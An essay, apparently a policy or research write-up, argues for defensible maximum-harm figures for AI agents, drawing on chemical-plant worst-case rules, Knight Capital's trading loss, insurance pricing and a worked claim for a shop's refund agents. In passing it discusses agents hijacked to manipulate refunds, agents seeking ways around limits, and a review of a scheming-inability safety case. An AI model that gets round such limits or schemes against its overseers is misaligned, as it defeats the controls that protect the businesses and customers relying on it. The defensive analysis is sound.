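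Bouke writes that raising the number of attempts never lowers the chance of an out-of-bounds effect. That is true if the agent behaves the same way under either limit, but it may not be if the agent reacts to the limit. Suppose an agent with five attempts knows how many are left, and on the last two its chance of going out of bounds rises from 0.2% to 1%. Its total risk is then 2.1%, compared with 1.5% in the original example, where the agent has ten attempts and doesn't know its limit. These numbers are also invented, but the example shows how a tighter limit could make harm more likely.

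The available measurements cover the quality of agents' work rather than harm. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which several agents shared the stages of a project under a budget of 80%, 50% or 30% of what they would have spent without a limit. In one version, an AI model divided the budget among the stages, while in the other it only estimated how much each stage would gain from extra money and an ordinary algorithm divided the budget. The algorithm's version kept more of the original quality, and its lead grew as the budget shrank and the projects became harder. So an AI model may manage a tight budget badly, but the experiment didn't test whether agents under pressure broke any rules.

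A tight budget could still make harm more likely. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect a coding project on a small budget to spend less on verification. That may be sensible for a program that a person will test anyway. But the shop's refund agent verifies a claim by checking whether the customer bought the item, and if it skips this check, it will pay more false claims. Microsoft's TokenOps makes a similar saving by design when it moves an agent to a cheaper model at 80% of the budget. If the cheaper model is easier to trick, harm is most likely while the agent spends the last fifth.

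Hiding the budget would prevent the agent from reacting to it, but the agent then couldn't prepare to stop, so a limit would be more likely to interrupt it halfway through a change. Foster proposes that agents scale back their work as the budget shrinks, which requires them to know how much is left. As a compromise, the software could hide the budget until the last job that fits, then let the agent finish that job and refuse to start another.

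Bouke proposes an experiment to measure how much it matters whether an agent knows its limit. Researchers would give agents the same tasks under several different limits, once with the limit hidden and once with it disclosed, and check whether results under some limits predict results under the others. A developer can run a smaller version with their own agent, as long as the logs record safe stops, blocked attempts and exhausted budgets separately.

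## Making a maximum-harm figure defensible

US law already requires a chemical plant that keeps more than a certain amount of a listed dangerous substance to analyse its worst possible leak and put the result in a risk plan. American stockbrokers have to block orders that would exceed preset limits, and insurers cap what they will pay for one event. All three industries work out a maximum loss from a quantity, as the refund shop does with its $10,000, so their rules are a guide to what support an outsider should expect for such a figure.

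### The largest tank

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* set out how chemical plants must calculate their worst case. The operator takes the largest amount that any one tank or pipe holds and, for a toxic gas, assumes that all of it escapes within ten minutes. The operator also assumes a light wind, stable air that disperses the gas slowly, and the highest temperature of the past three years. The operator then works out how far the gas would travel before it thinned to a concentration that the rule fixes for each substance, and how many people live within that distance. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of how likely the leak is. The operator's plan must also describe at least one more likely accident, so readers can compare the worst case with an ordinary one.

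Operators can assume a smaller worst-case release if written procedures keep a tank partly empty. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* explains that the agency allowed this because such controls had been reliable and it wanted to encourage plants to use them. Barriers that need no power or people, such as a dike around the tank, can reduce the estimate only if they would survive the accident itself. Alarms and other equipment that need power or people can't reduce it.

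A developer could treat an agent's limits the same way. A cap enforced by ordinary software outside the agent is like the dike, and it counts if it would still work with an attacker in control of the agent. A billing alert is like the alarm. A ceiling in the agent's prompt is a kind of written procedure, but it lacks the record of reliability that persuaded the EPA.

If a smaller amount of gas would spread further beyond the site than the largest amount, because it is at higher pressure or closer to the fence, the operator has to use the smaller amount as its worst case. Similarly, ten commands on a live database can do more damage than ten thousand on a test copy, so a developer can't find the worst case by looking for the highest limit.

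The rule counts only one tank at a time, a weakness that also matters for agents. The EPA confirms that an operator doesn't add together the contents of two tanks joined by a pipe with a closed valve. According to Primatech, a consultancy, the EPA later asked for comments on whether counting everything in one location would better represent the worst case, particularly where a plant stores many small containers together. Forty agents that run on one model resemble those containers, because whatever causes one to do harm may cause the others to do the same.

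Even so, the chemical calculation rests on a known relation between quantity and damage, which most agent limits lack. Engineers have models of how a gas spreads, and the rule states what concentration or blast pressure counts as harmful, so they can convert a number of tonnes into the distance the harm could reach. Nobody has a formula that turns ten million tokens into an amount of damage. The same number of tokens might produce a market report or get an attacker most of the way through a company's network. Limits on the money an agent can pay out are the main exception, because the amount lost is a direct measure of the harm.

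### Knight Capital's $2 million limit

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must also reject apparent duplicates and orders of abnormal size or price. The broker must keep these financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

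Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, was subject to this rule when it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new software on the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market missed one of them. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function used a counter to detect when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program and had not tested the function again.

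When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it didn't register that it had filled them and kept trading, making more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

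Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but no software stopped orders when the account went over it. Staff were supposed to notice on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits and ran late when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

A hard limit on the size of Knight's position would have helped, but a limit on the number of customer orders would not have, because each of the 212 orders led on average to almost 19,000 trades and a loss of about $2.2 million. Knight lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion it had bought and sold by mistake. At the same rate, a $2 million position would have cost it about $140,000, plus the losses on any orders already on their way to the market. An agent that looks for ways around a limit would be harder to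 stop than Knight's router, which contained no AI and had not been attacked.

### Insuring an agent

An insurance policy usually has a limit for each event and another for the whole year. If S is the loss, D the deductible, C the limit for one event and ρ the share that the customer has agreed to bear, then

insurer's payment = (1 − ρ) × min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Suppose an agent causes a $50,000 loss, and the policy has a $1,000 deductible, a $10,000 limit and a 10% customer's share. The insurer pays $9,000 and the customer bears the other $41,000. The contract gives the insurer a maximum-harm figure that holds whatever the agent does, but the customer still doesn't have one.

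Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, found no such records for AI agents and propose using the agents' logs instead. Their software scores each logged action by whether it is reversible, how much it can affect, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the run it comes, and how clearly the agent caused it. It then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets to estimate the loss the customer could claim.

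Compared with charging every customer of a product the same price, this method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 in a simulated set of customers. Experts who checked 300 of the estimates accepted 295 unchanged. On 1,000 logs of real coding agents, reviewing or stopping the actions that scored as risky cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The tests show only that the method is consistent with the paper's own rules, which generated all the losses. They don't show whether it predicts what insurers would have to pay. The rules also assume that an agent can't cause a loss by reading, but an agent that can browse the web can leak a secret by visiting a page.

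Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent can't be insured by itself. An insurer needs an agent with a fixed kind of task, restricted permissions and a history of comparable runs, and the shop's refund agents would fit that description. A large pool of such agents still might not protect the insurer, because a faulty model update could affect all of them at once. If q is the chance of such a shared failure, then as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy doesn't fall below

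q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)²

If there is a 1% chance of a shared failure that raises the loss per policy from the usual $100 to $10,000, the expected loss per policy is $199, and the standard deviation stays at about $985 however many policies the insurer sells. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public fund for such failures. An insurer that sold 1,000 policies with a yearly limit of $30,000 each could lose at most $30 million, but it would have to be able to pay all of that in one bad week.

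### A claim for the refund agents

The shop could state its own case in the same spirit. Suppose its forty agents share a daily cap of $5,000, and a member of staff checks the refunds every 12 hours. The claim might read:

> Between consecutive staff checks of the refunds, the forty refund agents can pay out at most $10,000 to people not entitled to it. The claim covers only money paid as refunds. It holds however the model behaves and whatever customers write. It applies to the agents, tools and limits in service on 1 December 2026 and expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the shop changes the model, a tool or a limit.

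Each of the five premises needs its own evidence and a note of any fact that would break the argument if true.

| Premise | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit holds | The refund system checks and records the shared total in one step, and it passes the test of forty simultaneous requests. | Somebody raises the cap in a busy week and forgets to lower it. |
| The limit covers every route and every agent | The agents' only network connection leads to a gateway with three tools, which read an order, pay a refund and write to the customer. | The shop adds a tool for gift codes, or an employee pays a refund because an agent asked for it. |
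| Each refund does a known amount of harm | The software refuses refunds above $200, and refunds that would cancel a service such as insurance. | The shop starts selling something whose refund costs it more than the price. |
| Harms add up | A second shared limit, on the number of refunds, keeps the shop below the level at which its card processor suspends accounts. | The processor lowers that level. |
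| Exposure ends | The agents stop after 12 hours unless a member of staff has checked the refunds and renewed their permission. | Staff renew it without checking. |

The limit on the number of refunds is necessary because $5,000 would pay for a thousand refunds of $5, which might be enough to get the account suspended. The shop would also have to list what the $10,000 leaves out:

- leaks of customers' names, addresses or orders
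- false or offensive messages, and promises that the shop has to keep
- losses to honest customers whose refunds the agents refuse or delay
- the cost of running the model
- refunds that staff pay themselves on an agent's advice

A leak could easily cost more than $10,000, so the claim doesn't establish that the agents are safe to use. The shop would need a separate argument about leaks, based on which records the agents can read and where they can send messages.

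*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims in safety cases into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based types, and a claim can belong to more than one. The shop's claim is mainly constraint-based because it depends on limits around the agents. A capability-based claim would be that the model can't do something harmful, such as break into a network.

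The distinction affects how long the claim stays valid. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases, like those for aircraft, rely on parts that behave the same way every time. But developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may update the model without notice. The refund claim avoids much of this problem because it relies on ordinary software. Its premise about routes is the one most likely to fail when the model changes.

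That is why the claim expires after three months or when the model changes. Chemical plants must review their calculations every five years, and within six months of a change that could double or halve the distance the gas would travel. Those intervals are too long for agents, given how quickly newer models overtook older ones in AISI's tests.

### When nobody defines severe harm

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why a claim has to name the harm it covers. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and described the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

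The safety case never defined "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had described it as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers couldn't assess the claim without a threshold, so they chose one from the literature: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

The choice of threshold affects the reviewers' own objections. Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops anyone less stealthy. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Knight Capital's accident cost it $460 million,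 which is less than half the reviewers' threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample by their own definition. Both would be counterexamples with a threshold of $100 million, and the safety case doesn't indicate which threshold Google DeepMind meant.

The reviewers found similar gaps elsewhere in the safety case. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was unclear whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory, or how long the conclusion would stay valid. They recommended that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also praised this one for being more explicit than most public justifications of its kind, so less careful documents probably have more gaps.

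The refund claim is much narrower, so it is easier to check. If the shop had written that its agents "cannot cause serious harm", a critic and the shop could disagree about whether a leaked address is serious. Testing whether the agents can pay out $10,200 doesn't require settling that question.

### How high to set the limit

A defensible figure can still come from a badly chosen limit. The SEC's rule requires brokers to have thresholds but doesn't specify how high. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the SEC's staff said in 2014 that choosing one takes "reasonable business judgment", and offered no further method.

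*Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists what goes wrong when firms set their own limits. FINRA's examiners find firms whose limits are unreasonable for their business, or that kept no record of why they chose them. Some raise a limit during the day without approval and don't put it back. Others exclude certain kinds of orders, or run several separate controls without checking the total. FINRA recommends hard blocks, regular tests of those blocks, and checks that temporary increases end on time. An operator of AI agents could adopt this list almost unchanged.

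The cap also has to suit the work. Suppose the shop's busiest day last year brought $4,200 of legitimate refunds. A $5,000 cap would have allowed all of them, and it is workable if the shop can afford to lose $10,000. If the busiest day brought $30,000 of refunds, a cap that allowed them would raise the maximum loss to at least $60,000. A shop that couldn't afford this would have to have staff approve refunds beyond the first $5,000 each day, or check refunds more often and reset the cap at each check instead of at midnight.

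For agents that do research or write software, a budget large enough for the work may also be large enough for almost anything else. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A daily cap at that level would interrupt about half the researchers, yet still cover about 14 successful attacks on AISI's hardest simulated network at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168. We can infer little from this about attacks on real companies.

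Token budgets have the same problem. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a benchmark of long programming tasks in which the average run used 27.2 million tokens. A budget set at that average would interrupt many of the longer runs, so a developer would have to set it higher, perhaps at 50 million. That is more than the 30 million tokens that models needed to complete AISI's 32-step attack.

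A company can set separate limits for an agent's work and for the harm it can do, so that neither limit has to be a compromise between the two. It can give a research agent a large budget for tokens and a very small one for actions that affect anything outside its test environment. For example, the agent might spend $5,000 a day on model use, make no payments and propose at most ten changes to shared code, each reviewed by a person. The $5,000 then limits only the bill, and the other restrictions limit the damage. This works only as long as permissions and isolation keep the test environment separate.

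### What official guidance asks for

Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends rate limits in one item of a long list, as a way to interrupt long tasks and disrupt attacks. Most of its advice concerns narrow permissions, isolation, monitoring and human approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting important records.

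One example in the guidance resembles the refund shop. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on in a customer-support system, moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, and manipulates payments. The agencies blame broad access, outdated permission checks and poor separation between agents. A shared cap on refunds would also have limited the money lost, whichever agent the attacker reached. But the agencies' recommendations for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents don't include setting such a cap or calculating a maximum loss.

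In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to bound the risks before they deploy an agent, by limiting its tools, its autonomy and what it can affect. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to instructions in a prompt, and asks organisations to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law notes.

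The framework includes the example of Dayos, a company that graded its IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent alone handles the lowest grade, which is about 60% of requests and includes password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for the next 30% and never handles the remaining 10%, such as security changes. This is a sensible way to decide which actions an agent may take, but it doesn't limit how many passwords a hijacked agent could reset in an hour.

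IMDA's chapter on bounding risk doesn't call for a maximum-harm figure either, although one would help an organisation decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The closest requirements are in the financial rules. AP2 lets users set a maximum amount in a payment mandate, and an agent that trades through an American broker is subject to the broker's preset thresholds like any other customer. Neither limit is an estimate of harm, and most broker interfaces in the study of options-trading agents still allowed unlimited losses.

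### Whether to publish the figure

A published maximum is easier to prove wrong than a published probability. If a developer says a run has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious loss and such a loss happens the next day, the estimate may still have been right. But if the shop says its agents can't pay out more than $10,000 between checks and they pay out $10,200, at least one of the five premises was false, and the shop can find out which. Outsiders can also look for errors before anything goes wrong. For example, a customer who has received a gift code from one of the agents would know that the list of tools is incomplete.

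Publication could also improve the limits. The EPA credited plants for keeping tanks partly empty because it hoped more plants would do so. If customers, insurers or regulators compared maximum-harm figures, developers would have a similar reason to lower their caps, close unused routes and check their agents more often. Working out the figure is useful even if the developer keeps it private, because filling in the table for five premises will probably reveal a limit that nothing enforces.

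The argument against publishing a maximum-harm figure is that people will remember the number and forget what it leaves out. A buyer might prefer an agent with a figure of $5,000 to one with a figure of $50,000, even if only the first can read every customer's medical history. Developers can also lower a figure without making anything safer, by excluding another kind of harm. And calling a number "the maximum" suggests that somebody has considered everything. The EPA's official worst case counts only one tank, and in July 2012 Knight Capital could truthfully have reported a $2 million limit on the account that later ruined it.

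A maximum-harm figure is more misleading the larger the harms it excludes. For a refund agent that sees only the order it is working on, wrongful refunds may well be most of what can go wrong, in which case $10,000 is a fair description of the risk. For a coding agent with access to a live database, a figure of $100 for model fees would be accurate but nearly useless, because the agent could do far more damage to the database. A developer who can't bound the larger harm shouldn't publish the smaller figure on its own.

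The exclusions should also appear in the same sentence as the figure, so that anyone quoting the figure has to remove them deliberately. The shop could write that its agents can pay out at most $10,000 in wrongful refunds between staff checks, and that this figure doesn't cover harm from leaked customer data or from anything the agents say.
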